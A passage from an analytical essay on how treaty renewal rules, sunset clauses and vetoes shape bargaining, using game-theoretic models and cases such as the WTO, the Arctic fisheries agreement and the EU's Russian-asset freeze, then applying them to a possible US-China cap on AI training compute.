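In Fearon's example, each state loses between 1 and 2 a year without a deal, and only the state itself knows its exact loss. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state that loses 2 gives way immediately, while one that loses 1.5 holds out for about four years. The state that loses less without a deal is therefore more likely to get its preferred terms. If that state is the leader, it may win favourable terms in the first negotiation and then want a continuation default to protect them.

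However, a treaty that favours one side too much can be harder to enforce. Fearon showed that when two states would lose about as much from non-cooperation, an unequal deal gives the disadvantaged one a stronger temptation to cheat. A leader that uses an expiry date to move from a 50–50 division to 65–35 may therefore need better inspections to keep its gains.

### When power shifts faster than a bargain can adjust

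A leader whose lead is shrinking might reject any treaty that could be renegotiated later. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) explains that a deal can be impossible even when both sides know all the payoffs and would gain from one, because the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later.

One of Powell's examples comes from Fearon's later work on civil wars. A temporarily weak government wants to prevent a rebellion by promising lasting regional autonomy. The rebels know that it will want to take the autonomy back once it recovers, so they fight while it is still weak. Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups, party politics and preventive war. He concluded that bargaining must break down at some point if one side's guaranteed payoff is expected to shift in a single period by more than the total gain from agreement.

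To apply the condition to a leader and a laggard, suppose cooperation is worth 100, counting all future years. By breaking away now and exploiting its lead, the leader could secure 60 and leave the laggard with 20, so cooperation adds 20 to their combined total. A year later, the laggard will have caught up enough to guarantee itself 45, valued from today. This shift of 25 exceeds the 20 that cooperation adds.

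Even if the laggard gives up everything during the first year, it will demand at least 45 from then on. The leader can therefore expect no more than 55 from cooperating, so it breaks away to get 60. If the laggard's guaranteed payoff rose only to 35, the leader could expect up to 65, and a deal would be possible.

A continuation default might solve the problem if the laggard could not withdraw. The states could agree on a 62–38 division, which both prefer to the 60 and 20 they would get if the leader broke away at once. But if the laggard could leave after a year, it could credibly threaten to take 45 elsewhere, and the leader would again expect no more than 55. A lapse default with a renewal date in a year has the same weakness, because the leader cannot be sure the laggard will keep its promise once it is strong.

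Another solution is for the treaty to prevent the shift in power. If the laggard agrees to limits that keep it from catching up, its future bargaining power does not grow, so it has less to renounce. But limits on a military technology are unusually sensitive, because a concession today can weaken the state in every later negotiation. Powell (2006) includes bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power among the problems that can lead to war, and gives the Golan Heights in 1967 as an example.

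Powell's argument and Koremenos's work on shifting power suggest that the case for planned renegotiation depends on how fast power shifts. If power shifts slowly, planned renegotiation can adjust the terms in small steps, and neither state loses enough at any one step to abandon the treaty. If power is likely to shift a lot before the next renegotiation, the state that will lose power has a reason to act before the talks begin.

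### When today's terms become the next reversion point

Under a continuation default, a revised treaty becomes the starting point for the next revision, so a government that looks ahead may propose something other than the best terms it could get today. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, extended Romer and Rosenthal's setter model to two periods and allowed for changes in who can propose and who can veto. They had domestic politics in mind, but the reasoning also applies to a treaty that continues by default.

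On the strictness scale from 0 to 100, suppose the existing terms are at 40 and the proposer wants 100. The present responder's ideal is 60, so the proposer could get 80 now. Next year, a new government with an ideal of 70 will replace the responder. If the treaty is still at 40, the new government will accept 100, because 40 and 100 are equally far from 70. If the treaty is already at 80, the new government will refuse anything stricter.

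If the proposer took 80 now, it would be stuck at 80, but if it left the treaty at 40 for a year, it could have 100 afterwards. Waiting is better if the next agreement will last much longer than a year. Buisseret and Bernhardt call this "stepping back to leap forward". They cite an American environmental coalition that opposed a 2009 climate bill, partly because the public might think the problem was solved and stop pressing for more.

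An opponent of strict limits can have the reverse incentive. Suppose there are no limits now, and next year a proposer that wants 100 will face a responder whose ideal is 50. With a default of 0, the responder would accept 100. If the opponent concedes limits of 30 this year, that becomes the default, and the responder will accept no more than 70. The opponent is worse off this year but avoids a much stricter treaty later.

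Neither tactic works the same way under a lapse default, because the old terms are no longer the reversion point at renewal. If the treaty expires, the reversion point is 0 whether the previous terms were 30 or 80. A lapse default therefore lets supporters of strict limits accept modest terms at first without making stricter ones harder to obtain, but they risk losing even the modest terms.

The next government's preferences may also depend on what the present one signs. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) models an international agreement in which a foreign and a domestic government agree on a payment in return for the domestic government's cooperation. After an election, either side can propose a new payment. If the other side rejects it, the old payment remains on offer, but the domestic government can still stop cooperating.

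The domestic government's leverage comes from its willingness to walk away, so a hostile government can often extract more. Because voters know this, they have a reason to elect a hostile government when the inherited terms are poor and need improving, and a friendly one when the terms are generous and worth keeping. A foreign government may therefore offer a friendly partner better terms than it needs to for a signature, because they help that partner win re-election.

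When a treaty continues by default, generous terms can thus last longer because they reduce voter support for a government that would leave. This requires voters to pay attention to the treaty and understand what a different government could obtain. That seems more plausible for a national bailout or a large trade agreement than for the counting rules of an arms treaty.

Fear of setting a bad precedent does not have to lead to endless hard bargaining. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide a prize in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand. If their committed demands add up to more than the prize, they get nothing that period. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last successful division.

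Players in this model never commit to less than the whole prize when past divisions do not affect the future. If each division instead becomes the next reversion point, there are equilibria in which patient players each demand half in almost every period. Worse equilibria also exist, so this moderation is possible but not guaranteed. The players also have equal power throughout, so the result is more reassuring for two rivals of similar strength than for a laggard facing a growing lead.

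### A leader and a laggard in AI

For limits on advanced AI, the most important pair would probably be the United States and China. If the United States is ahead and expects to pull further ahead, it should prefer that the treaty lapse by default, unless the treaty already gives it a larger advantage or it fears an accident much more than China does. If it expects China to catch up, it should prefer that the treaty continue by default, and China should prefer that it lapse.

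The type of limit matters as much as the size of the gap. A cap on the computing power either state may use to train a system would reduce the value of having more chips, and might let a laggard catch up if it could copy the leader's methods or discover them independently. A ban on training anything more capable than each state's present systems would freeze the gap between those systems. Chip production and research on better methods might continue outside the limits, so the no-treaty payoffs could keep changing while the treaty worked as intended.

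The faster the technology moves, the harder those payoffs are to forecast. Suppose that, without a treaty, the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubled every four months. Over a five-year term it would double fifteen times, growing by a factor of 32,768. Systems that could complete a one-hour task at the start of the term could complete a task of about sixteen working years by the end.

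If the doubling time were seven months, five years would contain between eight and nine doublings, and the one-hour task would grow to about 380 hours, or nine and a half working weeks. Two governments could look at the same recent results, differ by three months in their estimate of the doubling time, and expect very different conditions on the expiry date. Either rate could also change. At a four-month doubling time, a term as long as the NPT's first 25 years would contain 75 doublings, so many that something would surely interrupt the trend first.

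The gap between two states is even more sensitive to small errors than the general pace. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every four months and starts eight months ahead, so its systems can complete tasks four times as long as the laggard's can. The table shows where the two states would be after five years without limits.

| Laggard's doubling time | Laggard's doublings in five years | Position after five years |
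|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | About 17 | The laggard is slightly ahead |
| 4 months | 15 | The leader's tasks are still four times as long |
| 4.5 months | About 13 | The leader's tasks are almost thirteen times as long |

A two-week difference in the laggard's doubling time can turn a constant lead into a closing or widening one. Even good measurements of the two states' best systems might not settle which row applies. Measuring chips, research staff or use in the economy could lead to different conclusions, since a laggard may match the leader's published methods while still short of chips. The no-treaty payoffs also describe military or economic advantage, which may not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks a system can complete.

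Conflicting forecasts can make a lapse default attractive to both states and then make renewal fail. Suppose the United States believes the no-treaty payoffs are 45 for itself and 15 for China, while China believes they are 25 for the United States and 45 for itself. Under a lapse default, the United States expects to get 65 and China expects to get 60. Each would get only 50 under continuation, so both accept the sunset clause. But their expectations add up to 125, and the treaty is worth only 100. Unless the forecasts converge before the deadline, renewal requires at least one state to accept much less than it expects.

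If each state instead believes that the other would gain more from a race, both will prefer continuation. The United States would expect 40 from a lapse default and China 35, both less than the 50 that continuation guarantees each of them. A permanent agreement may therefore be easiest to sign when both governments are pessimistic about their own prospects in a race.

The pace of AI also affects when the parties should decide on renewal. Under START I, the renewal meeting was set for a year before expiry. With a four-month doubling time, a forecast made at such a meeting would be three doublings out of date when the treaty ended. A later meeting would give the parties better information but less time to resolve a disagreement.

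Powell's condition creates a similar difficulty. If relative power could change sharply within a year, five years may be too long to wait before adjusting the terms, and a state that expects to fall behind might break away long before the renewal date. More frequent revisions would make each shift smaller, but under a lapse default, one refusal at any of them could end the treaty.

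## Can a treaty have an end date without giving one state a veto?

Frequent renewal dates let the parties adjust a treaty to new circumstances, but if the treaty lapses unless renewed, any party whose consent is required can end it at each date. Drafters can keep the dates and weaken this veto by changing whose agreement renewal needs, counting silence as consent, keeping obligations in force for a time after a refusal, or letting only some obligations end. These choices shift blocking power to someone else, and some of them work in a treaty with twenty parties but not in one with two.

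### Renewal by majority

If a majority can renew a treaty, no single opponent can end it. The undecided states then determine the outcome, because both camps need their votes. Hovi and Sprinz describe a similar shift in European environmental law. In the late 1980s, negotiations over catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, required unanimity. The talks stalled over small cars because too many governments were reluctant. Governments agreed on an ambitious standard after the rule changed to majority voting.

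Weighted votes can bring back the single-state veto. Some decisions of the International Monetary Fund need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States held 17 per cent when Hovi and Sprinz wrote, so it could block them alone. An AI treaty that allotted votes by computing power might also give a veto to the state with the most computing power.

A majority rule also fails if the outvoted state leaves. The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes cast to change its catch limits. In 1982 its members set the limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting a few years later, and promised to reassess the decision by 1990. Because 1990 was only a review date, the zero limits did not expire, and just over a quarter of the votes was enough to keep them. Japan tried for decades to lift the ban, lost another vote in 2018 and left the Commission in 2019. The ban never bound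 Norway, which had objected in time under a rule that lets members exempt themselves.

Two states cannot use this design at all, since a majority of two is both of them.

### One objection in the Arctic

In 2018, nine states and the European Union agreed to keep their fleets from unregulated commercial fishing in the international waters of the central Arctic Ocean. Article 13 of the text, published in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, sets a first term of 16 years, followed by five-year renewals unless any party formally objects. Canada Treaty Series' *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (2022) says the agreement entered into force for Canada on 25 June 2021. The agreement needed all ten ratifications to take effect, so the same date applies to every party, and the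 first term ends in June 2037.

Any one of the ten parties can therefore end the agreement for all of them.

A party can also withdraw alone on six months' notice under Article 12, and the agreement then continues among the others. A government that only wanted to fish would usually do better to withdraw than to object, because its fleet could start fishing while the others stayed away. An objection would free all ten fleets to compete. Objecting is therefore more useful as a threat, since it would remove a limit that the other nine parties value. They may doubt the threat, though, because carrying it out would also harm the objecting government's own fishermen.

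A written objection must reach Canada, which keeps the treaty's official documents, at least six months before the term ends. But a party may also object at the last meeting of the parties before expiry, and Article 13 does not say how early that meeting must take place. If the parties met in May 2037, one of them could end the agreement with a few weeks' warning.

The preamble says commercial fishing there is unlikely to become viable in the near future, so the parties give up little for now and have little reason to object. If their joint research programme finds a valuable stock, the limits and each party's power to end them will start to matter. A cap on AI systems that nobody can yet build would have the same weakness.

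### Decisions that stand unless everyone rejects them

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a rule that prevents a lone objector from vetoing a decision. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel of experts ruled on complaints by one member against another. A ruling had legal force only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Most losing governments let the rulings through, but the European Community blocked two against its banana import rules, in 1993 and 1994.

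Since 1995, WTO members have had to adopt a panel report within 60 days of its circulation unless one side appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it. Trade lawyers call this rule negative consensus. The winner is also a member, so the members can reject the report only if the winner agrees to give up its victory.

Applied to a treaty's term, the rule would renew the treaty unless every party objected. That reverses the Arctic clause, because no party could end the agreement for the others if any one of the ten wanted to keep it in force. The most committed supporter could then block its expiry, even if the terms no longer suited anyone else.

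Such a rule can also fail if one state can still block a related decision, as happened at the WTO. Negative consensus covered the adoption of reports, but appointing judges to the Appellate Body, which heard appeals, still required ordinary consensus. The United States accused the body of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. A losing government can now prevent the adoption of the report against it by appealing, because the body cannot hear the appeal. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case over its ban on nickel ore exports. The European Union, China and others had agreed in 2020 to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States did not join.

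An AI treaty with a secure extension clause would be open to the same tactic if its inspectorate needed every party's approval for a new director or an annual budget.

### Tails and partial reversion

A long tail, such as the one that keeps the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement in force until 2036, reduces the leverage a state gains by refusing renewal. A short tail reduces it much less. In the earlier bargaining example, a lapse default moved 15 points from Y to X. If both states discount each future year by 10 per cent, a one-year tail reduces that to 13.5 points. A one-year tail is useful mainly because it gives Y time to prepare and lets inspectors watch what X does before the limits end.

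A treaty's tail, the period it stays in force after a refusal to renew, binds a state only until that state can withdraw by another route. If the tail is ten years but any party can withdraw on six months' notice, a government determined to leave has to wait only six months.

Drafters can also make some obligations last longer than the rest. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases the parties when a treaty ends "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so a treaty may lawfully continue inspections after its limits expire. The London naval treaty of 1930 similarly set no time limit on its submarine rules.

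Partial reversion improves the reversion point and can change the bargain over renewal. Without a treaty, X would get 45 and Y 15. Suppose inspections continued after the treaty lapsed and both states could avoid building for the worst case, so that X would get 48 and Y 30. Under a lapse default, the Nash formula would then give X (100 + 48 − 30)/2, or 59, instead of 65. Y would gain six points in the renewal talks, even though the provision for continued inspections would take effect only if those talks failed.

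This works because inspections help Y more than X when the limits end. If inspections mostly helped X, perhaps by showing X how far behind Y was, they would raise X's leverage. Inspections may also be hard to continue. A state that has dropped a limit to build faster has less reason to admit the other side's inspectors and may see them as spies.

If other law already covers a subject, a treaty can refer to that law. In Article 14 of the Arctic agreement, the parties acknowledge that their duties under the law of the sea, including the duty to cooperate in managing fish stocks, would continue if the agreement expired. No comparable body of law limits AI training, so a treaty on it would have to set out any obligations that should continue after it expires.

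### A trigger tied to a verified event

A treaty can end or change when a specified event occurs rather than on a set date. The 2015 Iran resolution is best known for letting one participant's complaint bring back sanctions, but Galbraith points out that it also provided for the old sanctions to end when the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the agency had verified certain steps by Iran. Once the Security Council had adopted the resolution, no member had a further vote on whether Iran had done enough.

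This design gives blocking power to the verifier and to anyone who can obstruct its work. The parties also lose the chance to renegotiate when the triggering event occurs. The design suits events that an outsider can check, such as the removal of equipment from a site. "AI has become safe enough" would be a poor trigger, because two honest experts could disagree about it. A report that a named data centre had exceeded a computing limit would be better, if inspectors could get in.

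Galbraith suggests that others could have the power of activation, such as two permanent members acting together, a majority of the Council or another international organisation. She thought a low threshold was worth the risk in the Iran deal but advised higher ones in most other cases. Requiring two states to act together would protect against one government acting on a pretext. In a two-state treaty, however, the accused state would have to confirm the accusation, so an independent inspectorate is more practical.

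### How the EU removed a renewal veto

In December 2025, the European Union replaced the lapse default for a measure already in force, over the objections of a government that held a veto. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU had frozen about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, mostly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The freeze was part of the EU's sanctions and would lapse unless all member states agreed to renew it every six months, as Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) explains, so any one of them could have released the money by refusing.

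A veto over Ukraine policy could be very valuable to the state holding it. In December 2023, the European Commission released €10.2 billion of EU funds to Hungary while trying to persuade Prime Minister Viktor Orbán to drop his veto on €50 billion of aid for Ukraine. According to The Straits Times' *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release*, some members of the European Parliament saw the release as payment for his consent, which the Commission denied.

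By late 2025 the EU was considering a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen assets, and a failed renewal would have undermined it. On 12 December, the member states adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025), which forbids any transfer of the reserves. *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets* (Cook, 2025) reports that the aim was to stop Hungary and Slovakia from blocking the money's use. The regulation is based on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a provision for serious economic difficulties that requires only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population.

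The regulation is temporary by its own terms but has no end date. The Commission must review it by 31 December 2026 and every year after that. Under Article 6, the measures will "cease to apply" when Russia has ended the war, has paid reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to the European economy. Under the next paragraph, however, the Council winds the measures down by amending the regulation on a proposal from the Commission, so verified events alone may not end them. The third condition also requires a judgement that governments could dispute for years.

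Either Hungary or Slovakia could have ended the old freeze alone, but neither can do so under the new rule. Thirteen governments can keep the freeze in place by opposing an amendment, and so can four if they represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The Commission can also keep it in place by not proposing one.

Hungary and Slovakia did not support the regulation, and according to Banker's *"Банк России" съди ЕС в Люксембург за замразените руски активи* (2026), neither did Czechia. South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war* reported that Orbán accused the Commission, in cruder words, of systematically violating European law. Verfassungsblog argued that the Council lacked the power to adopt the regulation because its real purpose was foreign policy, for which the EU treaties require unanimity. The regulation's defence is that money returned to Russia would pay for more fighting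 and sabotage, which would damage the European economy. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, called the method a "legal workaround" and the freeze temporary "but possibly indefinite" in effect.

The Bank of Russia sued on 27 February 2026, claiming violations of its property rights, access to justice and sovereign immunity (The Insider's *Russia's central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg*). It also objected to the use of a qualified majority. In October, the EU's General Court admitted twelve member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to the case, according to РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026). Hungary brought its own action to annul the regulation (Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26*, 2026).

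Moving the freeze out of the foreign-policy rules may have made it easier to challenge. In another Hungarian case, about spending profits from the assets on arms for Ukraine, the General Court held that it had no jurisdiction because the decision was a matter of foreign policy (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). That limit on jurisdiction does not cover a regulation based on economic powers.

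Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election. In November his successor, Péter Magyar, withdrew two more cases about the profits. Világgazdaság's *Kiderült* (2026) lists only those two, and neither concerned the freeze.

The new rule has kept the reserves in place, but it has not produced agreement on using them. Belgium feared it would bear the financial risk of a loan backed by the assets, and the member states settled on an ordinary loan of €90 billion. In August 2026 a senior official said they did not want to reopen the question, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026). In November the Commission proposed another €45 billion loan, and the EU's ambassador in Kyiv said that bringing the assets into talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). 24 Chasa's *Руската централна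 банка е подала жалба в Европейския съд* reports that a Moscow court awarded the Bank of Russia 18.17 trillion roubles against Euroclear in May.

Parties to an ordinary treaty could rarely copy this manoeuvre. The EU had another legal basis with a lower voting threshold, and Hungary could not leave the freeze without leaving the Union. If one party to an arms treaty has a renewal veto, the others can only persuade it or sign a new treaty without it.

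### Would states refuse to join?

A government may refuse to sign a treaty that it cannot later stop, or may sign and then leave once it finds that it has no veto. Galbraith makes a version of this argument about the Security Council, where members are wary of resolutions that will be hard to undo. She argues that making a resolution easier to end can persuade a doubtful member to let it pass.

An end date is a poor remedy for a government's fear of being trapped in a treaty. Suppose that one year into a five-year term, a treaty starts to harm a state by 10 points a year. The state loses 40 points before the treaty expires if it can only veto renewal, but 10 if it can withdraw on twelve months' notice and gives notice immediately. Drafters can therefore replace the renewal veto, which lets one state end the treaty for everyone, with a withdrawal right that protects each state better.

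The objection is stronger when a government wants the veto for leverage. In the running example, X can expect 65 points under a lapse default and 50 under continuation. X would still sign a treaty with a continuation default, because it would get only 45 with no treaty, but it has a reason to ask for better terms at the start. Removing the veto then moves the hard bargaining from the renewal to the first negotiation. A state that expects its lead to grow will ask for the most, according to the earlier condition for leaders and laggards.

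The evidence on withdrawal is mixed. Japan left the Whaling Commission because it could not get the whaling ban lifted, but only more than 30 years after the ban took effect, and the other members kept their limits. An arms treaty between two rival powers, by contrast, would end if either one left. When Hungary lost its veto over the freeze on Russian reserves, it went to court rather than leave the EU, but leaving would have harmed it far more than the freeze did.

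Other parties can sometimes overcome a veto without removing it. When the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain was the most reluctant member, and the unanimity rule gave it a veto. Hovi and Sprinz recount that the other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and made concessions. This approach requires money and a holdout with several allies to win over, so it would not help in a treaty between two states.

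### What the AI texts provide

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not cap capabilities. It has no provisions on duration or extension, so it continues by default. Under Article 35, any party may leave by notifying the Council's secretary general. That party's obligations end on the first day of the month following a three-month notice period, and the other parties remain bound. Every party would have to accept an amendment adding an end date, so each could veto ending the convention that way.

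*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also continue by default, and states could withdraw with twelve months' notice. It is a 2025 draft by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. No single state could legally end the agreement for the others, but the United States or China probably could in practice, because neither would be likely to keep the limits for long after the other had left.

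To prevent this, the related draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a departing state to give up its large clusters of AI chips during the notice period. If the state complied, leaving would give it little advantage in a race. But a government leaving in order to race would have the strongest reason to keep its chips, and if it kept them, the remaining parties would have to enforce the clause against a nuclear power.

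Under the 2026 proposal *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, any signatory could block the move to the next phase unless the agreement named a smaller group to decide. The state least willing to tighten the limits could therefore block a stricter phase, and the most cautious state could block a looser one.

The United States and China have made at least one joint commitment on AI and weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in their accounts of the meeting, which contain no terms on duration, extension or withdrawal. The commitment is a political statement, so a later president could drop it without giving notice.

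| Text | Default | What one state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Continuation; silent on duration | Leave about three months after giving notice |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft (2025) | Continuation | Leave on twelve months' notice |
| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) | Each new phase needs agreement | Block the next phase, unless a named subset decides |
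| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Silent | Abandon it at any time |

### A clause for two states

Suppose X and Y agree to cap the computing power that either may use to train a single AI system. The treaty enters into force on 1 January 2028. A clause that combines several of these designs might provide that:

1. The cap lasts two years and renews for two more unless a party objects in writing at least six months before the end of the term.
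2. After an objection, the cap stays in force for twelve months beyond the end of the term. Until then, the objecting party may revoke its objection without the other's consent.
3. Inspections, and the duty to declare large training runs, continue for two years after the cap ends.
4. If the joint inspectorate reports that a party has exceeded the cap, or has refused access for 30 days, the other party may suspend the cap after a further 30 days.
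5. A party has no faster right to withdraw.

The treaty gives each state 50 points. In 2029, X asks for a higher cap for itself.

| Date | What X and Y do | What binds them |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | Their experts exchange data and forecasts | Cap and inspections |
| March 2029 | X demands a higher cap, and Y refuses | Cap and inspections |
| April–May 2029 | X threatens to object | Cap and inspections |
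| June 2029 | X sends its objection before the deadline on the 30th | Cap and inspections |
| July–December 2029 | They negotiate, and X may revoke | Cap and inspections |
| January 2030 | The term has ended and the tail begins | Cap and inspections |
| February–June 2030 | X builds a larger data centre, which the cap allows, and inspectors report it | Cap and inspections |
| July–November 2030 | Y starts its own preparations and decides whether to improve its offer | Cap and inspections |
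| December 2030 | X has its last chance to revoke | Cap and inspections |
| January 2031 | If X has not revoked, either state may exceed the old cap | Inspections and declarations |
| January 2033 | The inspectors leave | Nothing |

If X's government had been unable to decide in June 2029, the treaty would have renewed until the end of 2031. Because of the twelve-month tail, a later objection could not have ended the cap before the end of 2032. X has to commit to an objection to start the process, then wait 18 months for the result.

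The outcome in December 2030 depends on X's payoff without the cap. Suppose it is 48 with inspections still running, as in the example of partial reversion. X would lose two points by letting the cap end, so Y can refuse the demand and expect X to revoke. If X has become stronger and would get 55, it will let the cap end if Y refuses. Y would fall to 30 without the cap, so it should offer X terms worth at least 55 and keep up to 45 for itself. The clause stops X from profiting from a bluff, but it cannot keep X under the cap if X would do better without it.

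X could also get out more quickly by refusing access to the inspectors. Y could then suspend the cap about 60 days later, which would free both states in practice. X's refusal would openly break the treaty and give other governments grounds to respond, but that might not deter X if it expected a large military advantage.

The drafters could go further and have the cap renew automatically unless both states objected, much as the WTO adopts dispute reports unless its members agree by consensus to reject them. Neither state could then lawfully end the cap alone. But a government that expected to fall behind under such a cap might refuse to sign, and one that had signed might break it.

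Choosing the length of the tail is harder for AI than for missiles. If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubled every four months outside the treaty's limits, it would grow about 23-fold in the 18 months between the objection and the end of the cap. A state that thought a rival outside the treaty was overtaking it would not want to wait that long. A three-month deadline for objections and a six-month tail would cut the wait to nine months and the growth to less than fivefold, but Y would have half as long to prepare and inspectors would have less time to find out what X was building.
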